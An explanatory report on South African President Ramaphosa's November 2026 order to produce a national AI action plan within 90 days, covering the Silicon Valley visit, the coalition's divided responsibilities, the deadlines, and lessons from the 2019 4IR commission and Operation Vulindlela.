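# South Africa's 90-day order for a national AI action plan

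## The Silicon Valley visit and the government behind it

In November 2026 Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa, gave his government 90 days to write a national AI action plan, which should set out practical measures for using artificial intelligence, with targets, deadlines and responsible bodies. He gave the order in California, at the end of a week-long working visit to Silicon Valley. As of early December, the plan does not yet exist. South Africa also has no adopted national AI policy, a separate document on how the government intends to govern the technology. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, it has none because the communications minister had to withdraw the draft earlier in the year, as it cited works that an AI system had made up. So far there are only the president's order, which sets four priorities for the plan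 to develop, and a businessman's offer of the first money for a start-up fund.

### A coalition with little growth to share

South Africa has had a coalition government since mid-2024. In the May 2024 election, Ramaphosa's party, the African National Congress (ANC), lost the parliamentary majority it had held since 1994. It now shares a cabinet of 32 ministers with the Democratic Alliance (DA), formerly the main opposition, and several smaller parties.

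The Presidency, which is the president's office and staff, is responsible for producing the plan. Its minister, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, also speaks for Cabinet. The Presidency coordinates other departments but does not run schools, clinics or power stations. Its best-known way of getting departments to act is Operation Vulindlela, a unit shared with the National Treasury (the finance ministry) that pushes departments to carry out the economic reforms they are responsible for.

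The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, under Solly Malatsi of the DA, is responsible for the national AI policy. An ANC president's staff will write the action plan while a minister from a rival party rewrites the policy, and Mzekandaba found it unclear how the two will fit together. A committee of ministers on digital transformation also has its own roadmap to carry out. Ntshavheni told reporters in California that the lessons of the visit would feed into that committee's work, according to *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. She wondered aloud how to "rejig" the roadmap.

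The state of the economy explains much of the enthusiasm. Official unemployment stayed above 30 per cent in every quarter from late 2020 to the end of 2025. Over the ten years to 2024, the economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year on average, more slowly than the population. SAnews' *President woos Silicon Valley investors, targets 3% economic growth* (2026) reports that Ramaphosa named 3 per cent growth as the shared goal of government, business and citizens, and 5 or 6 per cent as his hope for the longer run. Between 2012 and 2025, South Africa reached 3 per cent only once, in the 2021 rebound after the pandemic.

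South Africans elected new municipal councils shortly before the trip, and the ANC did badly. Nzimande (2026), in *A luxurious Silicon Valley trip cannot fix what the South African government has broken*, wrote of a "historic election hammering". (Z. Thando Nzimande is a researcher and commentator, not to be confused with Blade Nzimande, the science minister.) On councils where no party had a majority, the parties were still bargaining over who would govern when Ramaphosa, who leads the ANC as well as the country, flew out. Municipalities matter to daily life because they supply water, look after local roads and, in much of the country, distribute electricity.

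### Who went

Most of the public record of the week comes from SAnews, which reported from California throughout. It gives a full account of what Ramaphosa told his hosts but includes little of what they said in reply.

The delegation numbered about 300 people from government, business, universities, research bodies and technology firms. In SAnews' *SA ready to become AI player, not just consumer* (2026), Ramaphosa counted 27 postgraduate students and about 24 start-ups among them. In his newsletter of 23 November, according to SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026), the figure is "at least 30" students, from universities and from technical and vocational colleges. The two numbers may well be compatible, because Ntshavheni described the 27 as master's and doctoral students, and a count of postgraduates would leave out the vocational-college student of electrical engineering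 mentioned in the newsletter.

Accounts also differ on how many ministers went. Tlhabi (2026), in *Beyond photo ops*, counted eight, and Nzimande counted nine. eNCA's *Ramaphosa visits US to explore AI opportunities* (2026) put the number at a quarter of the Cabinet, or eight of 32 ministers. The various reports together name eight portfolios: finance, international relations, science, communications, small business, electricity, trade and the Presidency itself. A ninth minister may also have gone. Either way, a large part of the national executive was away for a week, nine or ten time zones from home.

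### The week, day by day

Vincent Magwenya, the president's spokesman, set out the programme at a briefing in Pretoria on 12 November, which allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported in detail. He was describing plans, and for some of the stops, no later account confirms that they went ahead.

Ramaphosa landed on Saturday 14 November. Lisa Gillmor, the mayor of Santa Clara, and Roelf Meyer, South Africa's ambassador to the United States, met him. The South African Government's arrival notice, *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley, California, United States of America* (2026), described the trip as a learning visit that would inform the country's approach to AI. It also mentioned promoting South Africa to investors and safeguarding the country's "digital sovereignty", meaning its control over its own data and systems.

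Ramaphosa first gathered the delegation on Sunday. By Monday morning, *'We must act fast'* (Patel, 2026) had reported a 90-day deadline in the South African news. Ramaphosa later presented the action plan as a way of turning the lessons of the visit into results, but he had settled on a plan and a deadline before the main programme of company visits began.

Monday's main item was "Silicon Valley and the World", a conference organised by the news outlet Semafor. Ramaphosa also held a public conversation that day with Jonathan Karl of the American broadcaster ABC News. He called the trip "a journey of discovery and information gathering". He said he wanted AI that creates jobs and raises productivity, not AI that destroys jobs. Asked about the dangers, he backed international guardrails to keep the technology under human control and warned against autonomous weapons.

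The programme for Tuesday 17 November scheduled the delegation to visit Stanford University for meetings with venture capital investors and AI researchers, a tour of a robotics laboratory and an on-stage talk by President Ramaphosa. SAnews reported the talk on Friday without giving its date, so Tuesday is only the planned day. Ramaphosa told the audience that his government had improved electricity generation and was working on the ports and the rest of the freight network. He described a large three-year infrastructure budget as the "flywheel" of future growth. He said he was impressed that a university like Stanford takes part in creating companies, and by how quickly people in Silicon Valley act on ideas. *South Africa Is More Than a Data Centre Host* (allAfrica, 2026) reports him saying that bureaucracy holds ideas back in South Africa, whereas people in Silicon Valley run with them.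 The 90-day deadline fits that view, though his complaint about bureaucracy is odd given that he has headed the government since 2018.

South Africa's own conference was on Wednesday in San Jose. The programme for Thursday listed Alphabet, its subsidiary Google, and the networking equipment maker Cisco. The subjects were AI in online commerce, small business and government. On Friday 20 November the delegation was due at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, and at a Microsoft demonstration centre in Santa Clara, to discuss resilience against cyberattacks and digital sovereignty. The president's newsletter confirms that students visited the headquarters of Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Alphabet, but does not list Microsoft. The students also took part in events at Sacramento State University, which were not in the day-by-day programme.

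The visit had eight parallel tracks, each for a different part of the delegation: high-level meetings, trade and investment, the financing of digital infrastructure, energy, higher education and skills, small business, scientific research, and legal and governance questions. This partly explains the delegation's size. An official who had come to learn how investors finance data centres (buildings full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere) had little reason to meet the founder of a small start-up.

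Ramaphosa gave the 90-day order at a closing debrief with the delegation, which was home by the weekend.

### The case he put to investors

The theme of the 18 November conference was "Building the African AI Economy: Infrastructure, Investment and Innovation". It was the only day of the week on which South Africa was the host, a fact Ramaphosa stressed. In the official text of his speech, *President Cyril Ramaphosa*, he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the semiconductor, each of which had shifted the economic balance between nations. He wanted South Africa to benefit from the next shift.

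SAnews' *South Africa an AI infrastructure investment destination of choice* (2026) has the fullest account of the argument he then made. AI depends on minerals, electricity, data centres, telecommunications networks, research and manufacturing as well as software, he argued, and a country can earn money from any of these without having built a leading model. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only a small fraction of its data centre capacity. He said companies that want to serve the African market could put their computers in South Africa, which has some of the best sun and wind in the world, an industrial economy, a sophisticated financial system, a research base and good connections to the rest of the continent. He suggested that data centres or factories could take over land in coal communities where power stations are nearing the end of their working lives.

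The Presidency had brought figures to show what was at stake. The largest cloud companies were planning about $650 billion of capital spending on AI in 2026, and venture capitalists had invested $259 billion in AI in 2025, three-quarters of it in the United States. Even a small fraction of these sums would be large compared with what South Africa can raise itself.

The speech was franker than the usual investment pitch in two places. Ramaphosa conceded that data centres alone would not bring the jobs and industry the country needs. The gain has to come from local firms that make transformers, switchgear and cooling systems, people with the skills to maintain them, and new businesses that use the computing. He also called for a single coordinated offer to investors, so that a company wanting to build could get approvals, land and a grid connection through one clear process. This was a tacit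 admission that the government did not yet have such a process.

"We are not asking for charity," he told the room. He closed by saying the trip should be judged by the investments, partnerships, technologies and enterprises that follow, not by the number of companies visited or meetings held.

### What anyone signed

By that test, the visit has produced little so far. SAnews' long report on the conference describes many invitations and opportunities but mentions no signed agreement. SAnews' *Cabinet backs AI drive to boost economic growth and service delivery* (2026) reports Cabinet's review of the results, which Ntshavheni read out on 27 November. She named two results, a venture capital fund to buy shares in young companies and the order for an action plan. The fund's seed money comes from a South African entrepreneur, not from anyone in California.

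If an American company had committed to a data centre or a research laboratory, that statement would have been the natural place to announce it, so the omission is fair evidence that none had. It is weaker evidence about future investments, which can take months or years to negotiate. Ramaphosa had told his Stanford audience only that the delegation would go home "hopefully with a bag full of investments".

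The newsletter describes smaller, more believable contacts. The founder of an AI education platform pitched his company in person to a Google executive. A master's student from the Eastern Cape will apply what she saw to her research on AI in university curricula. Another young founder, whose company is building a language model for African languages, came away more confident that government and industry meant what they said.

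### Going to America without going to Washington

The trip took place while relations with the United States were strained. On 15 September Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, announced visa restrictions on South African officials whom Washington accuses of "race-based discrimination". Pretoria rejected the measure the next day as a distortion of its domestic policies, according to Xinhua's *South Africa prepared to engage with U.S. while safeguarding sovereignty, says president* (2026). The coalition disagrees on how to respond. *Pretoria needs US reset, says minister* (Motsoeneng, 2026) described a rift between the ANC and the DA, whose minister Dean Macpherson had taken a more conciliatory line. A month later Ambassador Meyer also urged repairing the relationship, according to *South Africa must repair strained US relationship, Roelf Meyer says* (Patel, 2026).

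Karl raised the quarrel with Ramaphosa on stage and called it a rupture. The president accepted that it had had "an impact that we are managing", according to SAnews' *South Africa-US relations must be based on mutual respect* (2026), and said that his government was still talking to Washington and correcting what he considers misinformation. The programme contains no meeting with the federal government. His hosts were companies, universities and a city mayor. About 600 American companies already operate in South Africa, and he may have been trying to maintain commercial ties while diplomatic relations were poor. There is no sign that the visit eased or worsened the political dispute.

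### The objections

Tlhabi's column appeared on 15 November, before the main programme had started. She objected mainly to the lack of explanation, arguing that a president who takes eight ministers and a large delegation abroad owes the public an account of why they all have to be there and what the country expects to gain. She also wanted any resulting deals to protect sovereignty, jobs, data and the public interest.

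Ntshavheni argued on 18 November that the delegation's mix of academics, venture capital investors, small and large businesses and officials had made discussions across sectors possible. Ramaphosa wrote that he had deliberately included young people so that they could see the leading companies from inside and build networks. Cabinet added that AI could bring investment, skills and a more responsive public administration. These are decent reasons for a varied delegation, but they do not explain why it needed 300 people, or why eight ministers had to go to San Jose rather than two or three.

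Nzimande objected that President Ramaphosa left in the middle of coalition talks to court American expertise and money instead of fixing water, electricity, roads and failing municipalities. "The optics are terrible," he wrote. Part of this criticism is misplaced, because municipalities are responsible for repairing pipes and local roads, and no national minister could have done much about them that week. The point about the talks is harder to dismiss. Ramaphosa's party had just lost heavily and was negotiating for control of councils across the country, and who controls those councils will affect whether anybody fixes the pipes. Cabinet's statement of 27 November called the visit strategically important but did not address its timing.

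eNCA raised a more practical difficulty on the day after the president's arrival. Data centres use a great deal of water and electricity, and the broadcaster described both as scarce in South Africa. Ramaphosa told his Stanford audience that the country now has "excess power". Both descriptions cannot be right for the same place at the same time, and investors will want to know which one applies where they mean to build.

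The government's public statements on the visit, from the arrival notice to Cabinet's defence two weeks later, do not say how much the trip cost. They also do not separate the people who travelled at public expense from the business leaders and investors who may have paid their own way, so multiplying 300 by the price of a ticket and a hotel room would not show what the public paid. The title of Nzimande's column calls the trip luxurious, but nobody outside government can check that until the Presidency publishes the bill.

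## What the president ordered and when it is due

Ramaphosa first spoke of 90 days on Sunday 15 November, the day after he landed. According to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa calls for homegrown AI innovation* (2026), he proposed that within 90 days of the delegation's return the country should choose a focused set of practical initiatives to carry out. These would include investment opportunities, partnerships in research and skills, and uses of AI in public services and the wider economy. A handful of officials could compile such a list from the offers and ideas they had collected in California. By Friday, the task for the same 90 days had grown to a national plan.

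### How the order grew

SAnews paraphrased the Sunday proposal, so Ramaphosa's own words may have been firmer or vaguer. Channel Africa, the state broadcaster's service for the rest of the continent, gave a similar account on 16 November, reporting in *SA President sets three-month deadline for practical AI initiatives* that he wanted the initiatives within three months of the delegation's return.

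Two of his ministers then described the deadline differently. On Wednesday 18 November, Ntshavheni told reporters that the 90 days were a benchmark for moving from discussions and commitments to implementation, SAnews reported. Blade Nzimande, the science minister, was more demanding when he closed the South African conference that day. He said the country must see projects under way and concrete partnerships within 45 to 90 days, "depending on what The President says", according to SAnews' *Nzimande calls for concrete AI projects following US visit* (2026).

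The president answered at Friday's debrief that he had decided on "a concrete national AI action plan within the next 90 days", according to SAnews' *President gives government 90 days to develop national AI action plan* (2026). Such a plan is much broader than a list of initiatives. In one respect, though, the order is less demanding than what Nzimande had asked for, because the government can meet it by finishing a document, even if no project has started.

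Ramaphosa seems to have seen that danger. He told the delegation that the mission would have failed if they came home with presentations, contacts and ideas but no programme for turning them into results. He ended the speech by calling on his listeners to replace "endless discussion with implementation", as quoted in *An open letter to the President* by Oosthuizen (2026), a specialist in strategic foresight.

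The president's newsletter of 23 November confirmed the plan. SAnews's report on the newsletter mentioned no deadline, but the omission is probably not significant, because Cabinet repeated the 90-day deadline later that week.

Cabinet's statement of 27 November is the nearest thing so far to a specification. As Ntshavheni read it out, the country should "finalise" a plan made up of practical initiatives across several sectors, with the aim of making South Africa an AI hub. SAnews quotes the matters that the plan must clarify:

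- which institutions are responsible for what;
- how to fund start-ups, on a "failing forward" approach, which presumably means accepting that many will fail and learning from them;
- proposals for investment partnerships to build infrastructure;
- improvements to public services such as healthcare, education and administration.

The change from "develop" to "finalise" may be just a drafter's word choice. If Cabinet chose the word deliberately, a draft in February would not be enough. A final plan would normally need Cabinet's approval, so the team would have to finish early enough for ministers to read and debate it before the deadline.

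### The four priorities

Ramaphosa set four priorities at the debrief:

1. Departments should find uses of AI that they can introduce quickly in education, healthcare, agriculture, public administration and service delivery.
2. South Africa should use its renewable energy and its electricity reforms to attract data centres and computing capacity (the specialised chips and machines that train and run AI models), and should sell computing to other countries as well as serving its own market.
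3. Universities, researchers, developers and start-ups should have access to advanced models, computing capacity, data and skills, and to more venture capital.
4. The country should prepare for the risks and disruptions of AI through cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure, regulation and retraining, and should keep the technology from deepening inequality.

Ramaphosa called these the foundation of a programme "capable of immediate implementation", but no department could implement them yet. SAnews' account of the speech gives no number, date or responsible minister for any of them. The priority on public services alone covers five areas of government, and most of the remaining work is choosing among them.

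Cabinet's list differs slightly from the president's. Both include public services and infrastructure, but the home-grown capability that the president wanted appears in Cabinet's version mainly as funding for start-ups. The passage that SAnews quotes does not mention preparing for risk, which was prominent in the newsletter four days earlier, where Ramaphosa asked for effective safeguards and independent evaluation of advanced AI systems. A spoken summary of a Cabinet meeting leaves many things out, and nothing suggests that ministers dropped this priority. Still, an official who worked only from Cabinet's wording could write a plan with no chapter on safety and think it was complete.

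### Counting the days

The due date depends on when the 90 days began. On 20 November Ramaphosa said "within the next 90 days", which makes the plan due by Thursday 18 February 2027. Cabinet counts from the delegation's return. SAnews' *President to lead delegation to Silicon Valley* (2026) gave Saturday 21 November as the last day of the visit, and Mzekandaba confirms that the delegation came home that weekend.

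| Date and speaker | What should exist | Count starts | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November, Ramaphosa | A set of practical initiatives | Return, 21 or 22 November | 19 or 20 February |
| 18 November, Blade Nzimande | Projects under way, concrete partnerships | 18 November | 2 January to 16 February |
| 20 November, Ramaphosa | A national AI action plan | 20 November | 18 February |
| 27 November, Cabinet | A finished action plan | Return, 21 or 22 November | 19 or 20 February |

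A day or two either way makes no practical difference, and 20 February is a Saturday. The holiday period before the deadline matters more. There are 61 working days from Monday 23 November to 18 February, excluding the public holidays on 16 December, Christmas Day and New Year's Day, and much of the South African government runs on a reduced staff from mid-December until early January. By 5 December, 15 of the 90 days had passed.

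The State of the Nation Address, the president's yearly speech to Parliament, will probably come before any of the February due dates for the plan. Ramaphosa said he would outline the programme's main elements there, but gave only the month of the speech. Since 2019 he has delivered every February address on a Thursday between the 6th and the 13th. If he does so again, the next one will be on 11 February 2027, day 83 of the 90.

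That sequence is workable, because the president can announce the outline one week and release the full plan the next, but it leaves less time for the main decisions. Cabinet usually prepares for the address at a planning meeting, known as a lekgotla, around late January. The team would need to have the main choices ready by then, which gives it about ten weeks after the debrief, including the summer holidays.

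Missing the date would have no legal consequence, because the 90 days come from a speech and a Cabinet statement rather than a statute that a court could enforce. SAnews' reports also mention no date for publishing the plan and no round of public comment, so the government could declare it finished on 18 February without outsiders being able to check. The address a week earlier would be harder to fudge, since the president gives it on live television with the opposition in the room.

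### What the instruction can and cannot do

The order carries political weight within the national government. Section 85 of the Constitution gives the president executive authority, which he exercises together with the rest of Cabinet, including by developing policy and coordinating departments. Under section 91, he appoints ministers, assigns their functions and can dismiss them, so a minister who ignored the order could be removed from office.

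Ramaphosa can dismiss a DA minister as lawfully as one from his own party, but he risks a backlash from a coalition partner whose votes he needs in Parliament. He took that risk in June 2025 when he dismissed Andrew Whitfield, a DA deputy minister who had travelled to the United States without his permission. The DA protested but stayed in the government. Dismissing a full minister over a late contribution to an AI plan would be a much bigger step, and he seems very unlikely to take it.

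The instruction creates no law. New duties on companies that sell AI systems, for example, would require Parliament to pass an Act, or a minister to make regulations under an Act that already allows them. Section 101 of the Constitution says that a presidential decision must be in writing if the president takes it under legislation or if it has legal consequences. A speech to a delegation in San Jose has no such consequences, but officials could start working on a plan without them.

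The order also provides no money. Spending from the National Revenue Fund, the state's main account, must be authorised by an Act of Parliament or the Constitution. Departments can redirect limited savings within their approved budgets, which might pay for a few trials of AI in public offices. Anything larger has to go through the Budget, which the finance minister usually presents in late February for the year that starts on 1 April. A plan that arrives on 18 February would reach the Treasury when that Budget was almost final. Unless officials reserve money earlier, based on a draft, the largest items could wait another year.

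The president also lacks the authority over provinces that he has over ministers. South Africa's nine provincial governments run most public schools and hospitals, and he cannot dismiss their premiers. Municipalities have their own elected councils. To carry out much of the priority on public services, the national government will therefore have to persuade provinces and municipalities, pay them or pass legislation.

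### A team without names

Ramaphosa wants a small, agile team to drive the process. The Presidency will lead it, with people from the relevant departments and agencies and expertise from business and universities. He said that it must be "a delivery mechanism", not another structure that produces reports without results. He wants its members to have clear responsibilities, work to fixed dates and measure their results. He promised the team "authority to coordinate" the rest of government. It should also find and remove obstacles and report regularly on progress.

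Neither SAnews' account of the speech nor Cabinet's statement a week later names the team's leader, lists its members or gives a date for its first meeting. On 4 December, Oosthuizen still described it only as a small team in the Presidency. The government may have chosen people without announcing them. If it has not, the delay is using up the 90 days, which run from the speech rather than from the first appointment.

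The description doesn't separate writing the plan from carrying it out. Writing it takes a few good drafters and quick answers from departments. Carrying it out takes years and different people, who know procurement, budgets and computer systems. Ramaphosa's 90-day deadline applies to writing the plan, although his word "delivery" fits carrying it out. If he picks a team for its speed in February, he may want a different one in 2029.

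"Authority to coordinate" could also mean only that the team can call meetings and ask for progress reports, or it could mean that the team can take a dispute straight to the president and get a ruling within days. Neither version would let it sign another department's permits or spend another department's budget, because those powers normally belong to the minister or official named in law. Operation Vulindlela has the same limit, but it has the National Treasury as a partner. SAnews does not report whether the Treasury will have a seat on the AI team. It probably should, because funding is among the things Cabinet wants the plan to settle.

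Ramaphosa did not say who the team would report to. If it reports to him in private, the public will learn of a missed target only if someone leaks it.

### Who else has a claim on AI

The committee of ministers on digital transformation already existed to do much of this work. Its 2025 roadmap deals largely with the groundwork for online government, including a digital identity for each citizen and systems that let departments exchange data. Many uses of AI in public services would depend on that groundwork. Oosthuizen lists digital identity among the things the government should fix before it pursues its Silicon Valley ambitions.

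When Ntshavheni asked on 18 November how to "rejig" the roadmap, she was treating the committee as the body that would follow up on the visit. Two days later the president announced a new team. Nobody has said publicly how the team and the committee will work together. The obvious arrangement would be for the team to draft the plan and the committee to approve it, since ministers can commit their departments and officials mostly cannot. Without such a rule, a department could get slightly different data-sharing requests from the two bodies, each with its own deadlines.

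The overlap with the communications department is more sensitive. In September Malatsi promised a new draft of the national AI policy by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). The action plan is due a few weeks before that and is supposed to include regulatory safeguards. Its drafters can leave the safeguards for Malatsi to write, or they can write them themselves, which would leave him with a decision the president has already announced.

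Ntshavheni's remarks in San Jose left the division of labour unclear. She told reporters that the government was still discussing whether the country needed guidelines or a policy framework for AI, and that compliance with guidelines would not be optional. Malatsi's department is already working on a policy. Ntshavheni was herself communications minister in 2022, when she launched an AI institute with two universities. That experience could help the two offices work together, but it could also tempt the Presidency to do the communications department's work itself.

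Several bodies could also be responsible for start-up funding. Stella Ndabeni, the small business minister, led the business delegation in California, where one of the entrepreneurs, Nomso Kana, asked for a larger budget for Ndabeni's department so that young companies could build their own models. Other proposals would rely on the development finance institutions, which are state-backed lenders and investors. Cabinet has also placed the whole effort under its economic development plan, GAIN, so the action plan will have to fit within it.

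Cabinet put institutional responsibilities first among the things the plan must clarify, which suggests that ministers know these are unclear. But it left the matter to a team led by the Presidency, which is one of the parties with a stake in the answer. A short written Cabinet decision in December on who drafts, who approves and who writes the rules would save the team from negotiating its own powers while writing the plan.

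### Andile Ngcaba's ten points

The president named one outside document as a source for the national plan, a 10-point plan by the businessman Andile Ngcaba. Ngcaba is executive chairman and founding partner of two investment firms, Convergence Partners and Solcon Capital. He was the top civil servant in the communications department from the mid-1990s until 2003.

Neither SAnews nor Mzekandaba lists the ten points, so their accounts don't show how much of the plan Ngcaba has in effect already written. The best guide to his thinking is what he said at a working lunch with the president on 18 November. In SAnews' *Business leaders propose R100m fund to accelerate SA’s AI ambitions* (2026), he argues that access to computing is among an AI company's largest costs and quickly uses up its cash. He offered to put up a quarter of a start-up fund worth R100 million (about $6 million at early 2026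 exchange rates) to make that access cheaper, and suggested that Ramaphosa launch it in the State of the Nation Address. It is not clear whether the fund is one of the ten points.

Ngcaba invests in technology, so he knows the field but also has a stake in what the plan contains. The same is true of most business people who could give useful advice on it. Their advice is still worth hearing, but their stake is a good reason to publish the ten points, so that readers can compare them with the finished plan and see which ones the government adopted.

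He has also argued for a minister of AI. Mzekandaba (2024), in *Andile Ngcaba lobbies for minister of AI*, reported that Ngcaba made the call in April 2024, at a celebration of 30 years of information technology in democratic South Africa. The communications department, whose responsibilities such a minister would presumably take over, hosted the event. A general election was a month away, and Ngcaba wanted the next administration to include the post.

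The idea had a precedent in the United Arab Emirates, which appointed the first AI minister in 2017. *Majority of respondents against SA appointing minister of AI* (Mkhwanazi, 2024) described a three-day poll on the LinkedIn page of ITWeb, the South African technology news site that had reported the idea, in which 68 per cent of 388 participants opposed it. The participants followed a technology publication and chose to answer, so the result is weak evidence about South Africans in general, despite the claim in the article's opening line. It does show that the proposal was unpopular even with an audience that one might expect to like it.

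Ramaphosa did not give any minister the AI title after the election, and in SAnews' reports from California, Ngcaba does not repeat the call. The idea still has some merit, because one minister with a clear mandate would settle who is in charge. But a new ministry needs staff, a budget and an agreement with every department that loses a function, and in this coalition it would also need a party to run it. None of that could happen by 18 February. A team inside the Presidency can start as soon as someone appoints it.

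## How earlier plans fared in South Africa and abroad

Ramaphosa has asked for a national technology plan before. In his State of the Nation Address on 7 February 2019, he told Parliament that he had appointed a Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (ITWeb, *South Africa's Ramaphosa appoints 4IR commission*, 2019). "Fourth Industrial Revolution", or 4IR, was then a popular name for the changes that AI, robotics, 3D printing and similar technologies might bring. The commission recommended much of what he now wants in the AI action plan, but most of its advice led to little. Operation Vulindlela, which he started a year and a half later, has done much better.

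### The commission of 2019

The commission had 30 members from business, universities, research bodies and the public sector, and Ramaphosa chaired it. Several of them are involved again now. Andile Ngcaba, whose 10-point plan is a source for the new one, was a commissioner, and TechCentral (2019), a South African technology news site, reported that he chaired the work on infrastructure and resources. Nomso Kana, who asked in California for more money for start-ups, was also a commissioner. Stella Ndabeni, now the small business minister, was then the communications minister and coordinated the government's 4IR programme.

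Charley Lewis, an independent analyst, was wary of the commission from the start. He told ITWeb in 2019 that it did not have "an illustrious series of predecessors". Former president Thabo Mbeki had set up a national commission on the information society, and a later broadband council had, in Lewis's view, drifted and then collapsed.

The commissioners began work in May 2019. At their first working session, on 8 June, they promised a strategy by March 2020, according to the South African government's *Minister Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams on Presidential Commission developing South Africa’s 4IR Strategy* (2019). Their main report is dated March 2020, the month South Africa entered its first Covid-19 lockdown. Ramaphosa received the recommendations on 6 August, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). The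 commission had taken about 15 months to deliver them, five times as long as the president now allows, and the minister published them in October.

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) made eight recommendations:

- invest in skills and retraining;
- set up an AI institute;
- start a state-led research programme on advanced manufacturing and new materials;
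- secure public data and make it usable;
- offer incentives to new industries;
- build infrastructure, including computing;
- update the law;
- create a council to coordinate all of this.

Most of Ramaphosa's four priorities of November 2026 already appear in that list or the text around it. The commissioners wanted technology in health, education and agriculture, stronger cybersecurity, and help for small technology firms. They also wrote that using technology to improve public services should rank above the state's other aims. The main addition in 2026 seems to be the idea of selling computing to other countries.

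The commissioners also knew that the government might ignore them. They asked for "clear accountability" and a timetable that the public could monitor, and they drew up a 12-month roadmap. The government would first review and adopt the recommendations. The council would then be created, followed by "detailed implementation strategies" for skills, data, industry, infrastructure and regulation. The roadmap did not assign a department or a budget to any step, and completing every step on time would have produced only a council and more documents.

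### What became of the recommendations

Twenty months after the recommendations were published, the columnist Steyn (2022) wrote in *SA lags several African countries on AI policy* that the government had implemented none of them. The government made a little progress in November 2022, when Ntshavheni launched the AI institute.

Tinyiko Maluleke reached a similar conclusion in 2025. He is vice-chancellor of Tshwane University of Technology, one of the institute's two founding partners, so he had some reason to speak well of what followed. In Ujamaa Live's *SA must get to grips with AI to progress with 4IR*, he acknowledged some progress but said the recommendations "have yet to be fully implemented, if at all".

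The commission had some influence on other plans. A case study by the International Science Council (2025) links the commission's advice on AI research to the science department's ten-year plan. But the legal work is still unfinished more than six years later. The communications department told Parliament this year that it aimed to open a revised version of the withdrawn AI policy for comment in January 2027, according to ITWeb.

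Several factors may explain the poor result, though the evidence does not show which mattered most. The recommendations reached the president during a pandemic, when the state was short of money and had other concerns. The commission could only advise. The communications department, which had led its secretariat and was the obvious body to follow up, lacked stable leadership. According to a South African parliamentary committee report, the department had no director-general, its top civil servant, for most of the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. It filled the post only in late 2023. Four ministers have run the department since Ramaphosa received the recommendations.

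Given this history, Ramaphosa's choice of the Presidency to lead the new team looks sensible. The history also shows that his personal involvement is not enough, since he chaired the commission.

### Operation Vulindlela

The Presidency and the National Treasury set up Operation Vulindlela (roughly, "open the way") in October 2020, the same month the minister published the commission's report. The unit's staff agree on a list of reforms with the departments responsible, check progress every quarter, and take blocked reforms to someone senior enough to unblock them.

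The unit is now in its second phase, with 30 reforms in electricity, freight, water, visas, local government, housing and digital services. On 24 November, four days after he ordered the AI plan, Ramaphosa gave the latest figures to the National Council of Provinces, the upper house of Parliament. According to allAfrica, he said 60 per cent of the reforms (18) were complete or on track, 30 per cent (nine) were "underway and progressing well", and 10 per cent (three) were receiving "targeted intervention".

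The nine reforms described as "progressing well" are probably late, because Ramaphosa could have counted them with the 18 if they were on schedule. The July progress report had a category for work that was delayed but continuing, and "progressing well" sounds like a milder term for the same thing. If so, 12 of the 30 reforms are behind schedule. That is still a respectable record for changes of this size, but less impressive than Ramaphosa made it sound.

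The July figures also show that delays varied by area of reform. According to *Operation Vulindlela reports broader sweep, though progress uneven in Q1* (Shomolekae, 2026), 60 per cent of the electricity reforms were late, as were half of those in local government and a quarter of those in water. In freight, 60 per cent were on track, and none of the visa reforms was late. The Department of Home Affairs controls visas largely on its own, whereas local government reform depends on elected councils that no minister commands. *Operation Vulindlela's municipal reforms behind schedule* (Slabbert, 2026) reported in November, just after the local elections, that municipal reform was still late.

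The newest quarterly report came out on 30 October. SAnews' *Operation Vulindlela implementation continues to make strides* (2026) describes its milestones but gives no overall count. The government launched an electronic travel authorisation in August. Transnet, the state freight company, made a profit of R4.6 billion in the year to March 2026 after losing R1.9 billion the year before.

Progress has been slower on digital services, which matter most for the AI plan. MyMzansi, a single online platform for government services, is a working prototype in a controlled test. A pilot that lets departments exchange data should finish in December. The country's best reform unit is about a year and a half into its second phase, and these projects are still being tested. An AI tool that needs data from several departments is unlikely to progress faster.

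Counting reforms can also give a misleading picture of results. Ramaphosa called electricity the most visible turnaround, and by late November the country had gone more than 550 days without scheduled power cuts. Yet in July more than half of the electricity reforms were late. Both can be true because power stations can break down less often, and households can install solar panels, while the government is still arguing over how to split up the state utility. The AI team could have the opposite problem and complete every item without noticeably improving any clinic or school.

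### What the unit had that the commission lacked

The most obvious difference is that the Treasury owns Operation Vulindlela jointly with the Presidency, so the people pushing a reform work close to those who decide on its funding. For example, cities that take part in the programme to fix electricity and water services in the largest cities must keep the revenue from these services separate, so that it can pay for pipes and cables. The government will allocate incentive money to them in 2027/28 according to how well they have done this. The Treasury can therefore give city councils a financial reason to change their accounts, which a president cannot order them to do.

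The unit's reforms differed from the commission's recommendations in being more specific. Anyone can check whether South Africa has launched an electronic travel authorisation or appointed a board for its new water agency, but "investing in human capital", as the commission recommended, has no clear end point. People often credit the unit's short list of reforms too, but that list had 30 items, while the commission made only eight recommendations.

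Operation Vulindlela officials brief the press every quarter. In *Third quarter Operation Vulindlela progress update*, the deputy finance minister, Masondo, described the briefings as a way to report back to the public and strengthen accountability. Outsiders know which reforms are late because of the unit's own figures. By contrast, after the commission reported, the public had to rely on columnists and vice-chancellors for news of its recommendations.

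Operation Vulindlela also had advantages that the AI team cannot copy. Economists and officials had argued for many of its reforms for years, and the Treasury had set out many of them in a 2019 growth strategy, so the unit could start by pushing for existing proposals instead of developing new ones. Daily blackouts also made it harder for ministers to put off a decision about the electricity market, whereas a shortage of AI causes South Africans no comparable daily hardship.

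### The American plan

The United States offers the closest foreign parallel, because its president also set a deadline in days. On 23 January 2025 Donald Trump signed an order that gave his staff 180 days to submit an AI action plan. According to the text on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, he put his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser in charge, working with the budget office and others. Unlike Ramaphosa's speech, the order settled who was responsible from the start.

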